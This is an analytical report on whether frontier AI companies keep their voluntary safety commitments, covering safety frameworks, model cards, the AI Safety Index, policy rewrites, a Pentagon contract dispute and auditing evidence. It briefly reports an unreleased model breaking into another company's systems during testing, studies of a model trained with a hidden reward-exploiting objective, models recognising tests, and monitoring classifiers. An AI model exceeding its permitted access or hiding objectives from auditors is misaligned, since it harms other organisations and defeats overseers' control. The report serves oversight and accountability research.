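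A promise with a deadline is easier to check than most of the promises made to the White House. Three companies had a safety framework when METR first compared them in August 2024, and 12 had one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists the companies that had not published one.

| | Original 16 signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
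| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published none | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the original 16 companies published a framework, although xAI's was at first only a draft. xAI's current version dates from 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Neither seems to have faced any formal consequence.

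Some companies published a framework but did not keep the rest of the promise. In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the signatories had not met every part of it. These included Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not. METR's count is more favourable because it records only whether a document exists.

A company's promise not to release a model above its own threshold is the most demanding part of its commitments and the hardest to enforce, because the company can avoid breaking it by raising the threshold.

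### Safety reports that came late or not at all

The White House signatories also promised to report publicly on significant new models. Developers usually do this in a model card or system card, which describes what a model can do and how they tested it. If the card comes out after the model, customers and outside experts have to start using or studying the model without it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not regard it as a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Google's and OpenAI's explanations may be reasonable, but both depend on the company's own view of which releases need a report, and a developer could release a model to millions of people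 while calling it experimental.

A report published on time may still describe tests that came too late for some purposes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This delay matters most for risks that do not depend on a public release, such as a model acting against its developer's wishes inside the company's own systems. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

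Reports can also leave out important tests. The Institute found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it graded. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, so researchers can measure how much the model helps.

Reporting is even less complete for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey in which researchers found that, of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Some of the other developers may have tested the underlying model, but an agent's tools and memory can create dangers that such a test would miss.

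### The review of July 2026

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an American public radio story that ran on 7 July, describes companies quietly backing away from safety measures, based on the latest AI Safety Index. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line.

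The Institute's staff examined version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026. One reviewer objected that Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. The Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks also dated from April 2026, and reviewers thought both companies had retreated from earlier promises to pause. OpenAI's framework was the April 2025 version, which allows weaker safeguards if a competitor lacks them, so OpenAI's retreat was more than a year old when the story appeared.

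The companies had also expanded their commitments in some areas. Google DeepMind now covered manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta had added loss of control to its list of risks and promised to publish a description of how its models should behave. Anthropic had committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A framework can therefore describe dangers more thoroughly while requiring less of the company when they arise. The Institute's key findings do not show the old and new wording side by side, so readers have to compare the versions to judge how much each company gave up.

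Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported on the index, carried a reply from Mistral but none from the four companies accused of retreating. Mistral, which had come last, said the grading penalised companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a fair criticism of the grading, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

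In December 2025, companies had answered the previous edition in general terms. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities", and OpenAI said it tested its models rigorously, as The American Bazaar reported. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what seemed to be an automated message.

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since expressed support for a pause, but only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. This position is consistent with the new frameworks. If the companies are right that pausing alone achieves little, their earlier promises were a mistake, and correcting them was honest. The change also means that the public can no longer rely on any of these companies to pause alone.

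### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed it. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in the domains they knew about, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

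| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

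Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by 0.02 points. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The missing information may have lowered its score, although reviewers also criticized it over reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of people, including minors.

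The main finding, that no company scored above a C+, depends on which domains are graded. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, counts for a sixth of the score, although the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Without it, Anthropic would score about 2.9, a B−. There is good reason to include it, since several of these companies say they are trying to build such systems, but a reader who cares mainly about present harms would judge the companies less harshly.

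Axios also points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. Two indicators are especially awkward because one rewards companies for answering the Institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 call it organised to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could disagree with that call and still be careful. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much these indicators affected the results.

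The Institute admits it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Like Wang and colleagues, it also finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

The index is most useful where it compares a policy with what happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies to protect employees who report wrongdoing, and Meta and Google DeepMind have described theirs in the survey or published related documents. But reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. For Meta, they cited its enforcement of an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Journalists and former employees can sometimes supply this kind of evidence, which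 companies are unlikely to publish themselves.

### What only inside access could reveal

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do well in both the White House study and the index, and Anthropic and OpenAI also led the audit of frameworks against 65 criteria. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three assessments rely mainly on company documents, so a company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well in all of them. The Future of Life Institute also took its framework indicators and some of its evidence for the index from SaferAI, whose staff carried out the audit.

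Companies have mostly kept promises to publish information, particularly when there was a deadline or a commercial benefit. There is much less evidence that they have kept promises to protect model weights or allow independent checks, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to stop. Self-regulation theory predicts roughly this pattern, since a firm has most reason to keep promises that are easy to keep or easy for others to observe.

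None of these checks could show whether a company has released a model that it should have withheld under its own framework. Suppose two developers each publish a card stating that a new model cannot give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. One spent weeks trying to draw out the model's full abilities, while the other ran a short test and stopped when the model refused to answer. Their cards might look similar, and both would earn the same point on a yes-or-no indicator.

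An assessor with inside access could read the test logs, repeat the test and ask staff whether anyone had objected to the result. They could also try to reach the model weights without permission, or check whether managers had overruled a safety team. Records of delayed or cancelled releases would be especially informative, because they would show whether a framework had ever constrained the company. A developer whose framework has never delayed a release may have built only safe models, or it may have set its thresholds so high that no model reached them.

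## Cases in which a company's own rule came under pressure

Since 2018, a few AI companies have had to choose in public between one of their own rules and something they wanted, such as a contract or a position among the leading developers. Some companies kept the rule and others rewrote it. These cases became known because they were striking, so they show what can happen but not how often. They would probably not include a developer that quietly cancelled a dangerous training run or ignored its own threshold.

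When a company changes its own rule, outsiders can check whether it announced the change, whether it explained it, and whether it made the change before or after the old rule would have applied. These checks help them tell whether the company learned something or just weakened the rule.

### Limits on military use

Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October it decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so the principles may have cost it less than the contract's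 full value.

The pressure grew as more of Google's competitors took on defence work. In late 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, Anthropic began supplying Claude to them through Palantir, and OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles without the list of excluded uses. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together, including on national security. They did not mention the weapons pledge, and reporters discovered its removal by comparing the old and new texts.

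Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but this is a much looser limit because international law permits most weapons. Nobody outside Google had the power to stop the change, and Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law.

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either barred use, but that a contractor should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.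 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally used for firms with links to foreign adversaries. This also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It accepted lawful use, but said the agreement reflected its own opposition to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

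Anthropic sued in March to overturn the designation. A court can decide whether the government was entitled to punish the company this way, but it can't make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic kept its rule even though doing so hurt the company, so the dispute is good evidence that a company can hold to its own rule under pressure. It is much weaker evidence that such a rule changes what a government does, because a government that dislikes one supplier's limits can go to another. A statute against autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. The officials also had a fair point about authority, since nobody elected Amodei or his board. But that is a reason for Congress to set the limits, and it doesn't show that there should be none.

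### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic gave up a different rule. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

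Anthropic had been under growing pressure from two sources. On 10 February it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and took more subjective judgement than the company wanted. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The other pressure was commercial. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

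In the policy itself, Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if one paused while the others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

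The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could replace or dramatically speed up a top research team. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to research stronger security, closely monitor its internal AI development, test its models' behaviour, and publish reports on risk. It says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

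Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparably advanced model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, in which case Anthropic must match their level of safety. Neither seems likely while several developers have similarly advanced models and no agreed way to check each other's safeguards. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may also pause whenever it thinks fit, as it already could.

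Anthropic must also explain in its regular Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this case through numbered claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

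The rewrite divided people who follow the company closely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a series of blog posts, Mowshowitz reports that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. He objects that the company now promises to make a good argument for each release but also decides what counts as a good argument. He thinks this leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models.

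An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. People who thought Anthropic had bound itself had therefore, in the employee's view, misunderstood the policy. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of bad faith, but it implies that the original promise was never as firm as it sounded.

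*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more mixed. GovAI values the new reports and goals, although they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It prefers honesty about constraints to a commitment that a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

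### The goals that replaced it

Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, most with target dates. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic (2026) logs every change, so readers can follow what happened to each goal.

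| Goal | Target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic started two. It postponed one project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September, then said it had "broadly achieved" both |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside volunteers can | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
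| Keep Claude in line with its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July and retired in October |
| Make a long list of internal security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added work on its data centres |

Anthropic tested its automated method of finding jailbreaks on eight questions from its reward programme, using three generations of its biological weapons filters. The method beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the human contest had taken weeks or months.

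The goal about Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants the model to behave, went less well. Anthropic had planned regular checks of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing them routinely because they revealed no problems that existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had not challenged its own arguments about the model's safety as extensively as it had intended. It then retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals work best, leaving the roadmap with no dated goal under that heading.

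Anthropic also changed the definition of one of its most important thresholds. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI or merely doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress. In its example, a normal year's improvements in computing power and algorithms are together worth a ninefold increase in scale. Two years of progress in one would therefore be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve.

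In July the company added that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, in a stock-market filing, where misleading statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, though not with certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a particular model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

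Under the current policy, meeting the threshold requires a pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds. It can also require an outside review, but only if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. We can't tell whether version 2.2 would have stopped Anthropic's work in November, because the definition has changed and the company had not identified a released model that met it. But Anthropic may have dropped the old promise only months before the situation it was written for arose.

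### OpenAI's critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar situation while its old rule was still in force. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model has critical cyber ability if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said such a model would need safeguards during development as well as at release, and that it would halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

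On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model might have reached this threshold, and by 1 September it was treating the model as critical. Constantin reports that the company had paused work on Astra, including about two weeks of training to prepare models for release, and had put its largest training run on hold. Another safety failure became public that summer. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

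OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI now requires them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on all models at least as capable as its Sol model.

The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties safeguards to a developer's estimate of its model's ability can fail this way even when the company follows it in good faith.

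The pause is better evidence for the framework. The developer stopped some of its most valuable work, and said so publicly, after finding that a model might be past its most serious threshold. But one of its models had just broken into another firm's computers, and the company might have stopped for that reason alone, so outsiders can't tell how much the written rule mattered.

In the same statement, OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The old text may well have stopped fitting its newest systems, because OpenAI set the thresholds before any model was near them and could easily have misjudged which safeguards would matter. But a company that revises a rule while the rule is blocking a valuable model has a strong reason to make the new version easier to satisfy. The clearest check is whether the new version would still have required OpenAI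 to halt work on Astra.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Nine months after giving up its duty to pause unilaterally, Anthropic delayed a model release on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company was holding back its latest model for six weeks because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for a model this capable (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said the release could slip further if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson mentions no delay to training.

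Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, faster than people can check them. The wait gives staff and outside evaluators time to find problems in a model before training can pass them on to the next one.

As far as the published policy shows, the delay was Anthropic's own decision. The announcement also suited the company politically. It came less than a month after US midterm elections marked by a backlash against AI. Democrats, who won the House of Representatives, had called AI regulation a top priority. The timing fits the theory that firms restrain themselves more when legislation looks likely.

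Critics had been asking for far more. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Mowshowitz had written in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that the company sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times is deeply disappointing.

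Amodei wants the law to go further than his company has gone. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He would rather slow the field by pausing the training and release of models that lack adequate safeguards than by limiting computing power for research, because pauses reward companies for making models safer. He suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

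A company might ask for a law requiring a longer wait than it will accept alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer is 12 weeks ahead of its closest rival. If only the leader waits two weeks before using each new model to build the next, it loses two weeks of its lead with every generation, and the rival catches up after six generations. A 12-week wait would use up the lead in one generation. If the law makes both developers wait equally long, the leader stays 12 weeks ahead however long the wait is.

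The length of a voluntary wait may therefore depend more on how long a company can hold back without losing too much to competitors than on how much time proper testing takes. Amodei suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. A company also loses less by obeying a rule if its competitors are bound by it too. This is a good argument for a law, although a company in the lead would also benefit from a law that kept competitors from overtaking it.

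### Learning or weakening

Anthropic had earlier made two small, well-documented changes to its policy. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the same update, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests. In May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal it. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

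| Change | Announced? | Explained? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | After missing the old deadline |
| Google drops its excluded uses, February 2025 | Partly: new principles, but no mention of the weapons pledge | In general terms | Unknown |
| Anthropic narrows a security standard, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Eight days before first applying it |
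| Anthropic ends its duty to pause alone, February 2026 | Yes | At length | Before the duty applied, but with a threshold getting harder to rule out |
| Anthropic redefines its research threshold, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Four months before declaring it met |
| OpenAI starts rewriting its framework, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | After Astra may have crossed the threshold |

Google's revision was the least open. The others were all announced and explained, but that is easy for a company to do. Timing is more informative, though still not decisive. A developer knows what it is about to release, so it can change a rule shortly before the rule applies and truthfully say that it never broke it. The 2025 change to the security standard may have been sensible, but its date is also consistent with Anthropic having been unable to meet the original.

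Anthropic's later conduct suggests that it did not redefine the research threshold in July to avoid reaching it. The change made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, but Anthropic declared it met four months later, based partly on models it had not yet built. A company trying to avoid that result could easily have waited. However, the February rewrite had already made the declaration much less burdensome for Anthropic, which weakens this evidence.

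California's Senate Bill 53 requires notice and justification, which cover the first two parts of this test, but a large developer can still choose when to make the change.

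## Experiments and interviews: whether codes and auditors change behaviour

A single case, such as OpenAI's pause on Astra, often has several possible causes. An experiment can separate them by applying a rule, or a new kind of audit, to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. There are too few frontier developers for such a trial, so the nearest evidence comes from software engineers who read a code of ethics, factories in India that lost control over their auditors, and interviews with people who apply AI principles inside companies.

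### Showing engineers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes what people say they would do. They gave 105 professional developers and 63 software engineering students 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem at work. Half of the participants first read the code, with an instruction to consider it. The other half read only that ethics was important.

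The two halves gave much the same answers. In a 2018 press release from NC State, the researchers' university, Emerson Murphy-Hill said they were "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions. The participants only said what they would do, so following the code would have required no sacrifice. A real decision, with a deadline or a bonus at stake, would presumably be a harder test.

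A study of this size can miss a modest effect. For example, if 84 people in each group answered yes or no to one scenario, and reading the code raised the share choosing the ethical option from 50% to 72%, the researchers would probably detect the difference. A rise to 60% would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. Using 11 scenarios makes it less likely that the researchers missed a large general effect, but the code could still have helped a little.

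A much larger experiment in psychology also casts doubt on the effect of brief moral reminders. An influential 2008 study had found that people cheated less on a paid test if they first tried to recall the Ten Commandments. Bruno Verschuere, Ewout Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated it across many laboratories, with 4,674 people in the main analysis. Among people who could cheat, those who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed to have solved on average 0.11 more problems than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

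Neither experiment tested a code that an employer teaches and enforces. Participants could forget the ACM code as soon as they finished, whereas an engineer who ignores Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard breaks a work rule. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled decades of research on unethical choices at work. After they controlled for other features of the workplace, having a code made no detectable difference, but enforcing it was associated with fewer unethical choices. Most of that research relied on surveys, and the link may arise partly because honest companies are more willing to enforce their codes.

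McNamara and colleagues also found that participants who knew of a real case of an unethical practice from the news were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample for this question was very small, and conscientious people may follow such news more closely. If the effect is real, engineers may learn more from a concrete case than from a general principle.

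### Who can stop a launch

Interviews can explain why a sincere principle has little effect on a product. Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Rumman Chowdhury interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies that acted on ethical problems only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Staff often worked on these problems on top of their regular jobs, and this work seldom counted towards promotion.

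*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, describes three obstacles faced by employees whose job was to get ethics into products. Product teams organised their work around launches, so anyone who raised a problem late was asking colleagues to delay one. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and it is difficult to measure harm that didn't happen. Companies also reorganised teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the contacts they relied on to persuade people.

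Ethics staff therefore had responsibility but little authority. Raising a concern could damage a career, and Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21. They found similar limits elsewhere in the industry, where even relatively powerful software engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns.

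A review can stop a product if the reviewers have authority and see the product early enough. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had spent weeks discussing a financial firm's request for AI to help decide whom to lend to, then turned it down. Google had also blocked features for analysing emotions, and Microsoft had restricted software that imitates voices. Panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions. The lending system was still an idea, so nobody had to abandon a finished product.

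A launch is much harder to stop when its date is set before safety testing is finished. In 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a planned launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on its safety process, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

These interview studies are small, and people who agree to talk about ethics at work may be unusually frustrated. The studies also describe companies before most frontier safety frameworks existed. Those frameworks have since given some safety teams a formal role in release decisions, but who has the final say is still an issue. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can decide without its Safety Advisory Group.

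### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outside auditor may depend on the company for its next contract, though not for a promotion. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when that dependence ends. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditor's report went to the regulator, which could order the plant to close.

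The trial covered 473 plants and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- A random draw, and not the plant, decided which auditor a plant got.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants, without warning the auditors, and repeated their measurements.
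- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings were just below the limit.

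Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Many of them audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they became more truthful only where the rules had changed. This is good evidence that the false reports came from the incentives and not the auditors' character.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across air and water pollutants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution between plants. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. They also risked the most from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

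The trial tested all the changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, for example. Gujarat's regulator added random assignment to its regular audit scheme in 2015 because of the results.

More checking doesn't always have this effect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists reported another trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen plants. Those plants became only slightly more compliant. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they suspected of the worst violations, and many of the extra visits went to plants where there was less to find.

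### Why a model is harder to audit than a chimney

An AI evaluator who depends on a developer for money or access has the same conflict of interest as auditors had under Gujarat's old system. But Gujarat's remedies are harder to copy for AI because they relied on an agreed measure. The law set a numerical limit on particles, and a second engineer could test the same chimney to check whether the auditor had told the truth.

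METR, the non-profit that compares safety frameworks, had no such measure when it assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. But METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and other reasonable analyses of the benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's own threshold refers to a doubling, although against a different baseline, so the choice of method could decide whether the company seems to have crossed it.

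Repeating a measurement can expose a false reading, but an assessor and a company can still disagree about how to judge the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

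One way to test AI auditors is to give them a problem with a known answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not.

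This evidence comes from only one model and four teams, but it suggests that an auditor's access can matter as much as honesty. In place of Gujarat's repeat measurements, a regulator could give evaluators a few models with planted flaws among the real ones and record which ones noticed. This would only test whether evaluators can find the kinds of flaws somebody thought to plant, and real models may have others.

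### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. Anthropic chose METR, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that the work had begun. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

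Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this test. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of research speed, although Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably manage without Anthropic's goodwill. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic, may find it harder to be independent because it has a commercial partnership with the company to bring Claude to businesses.

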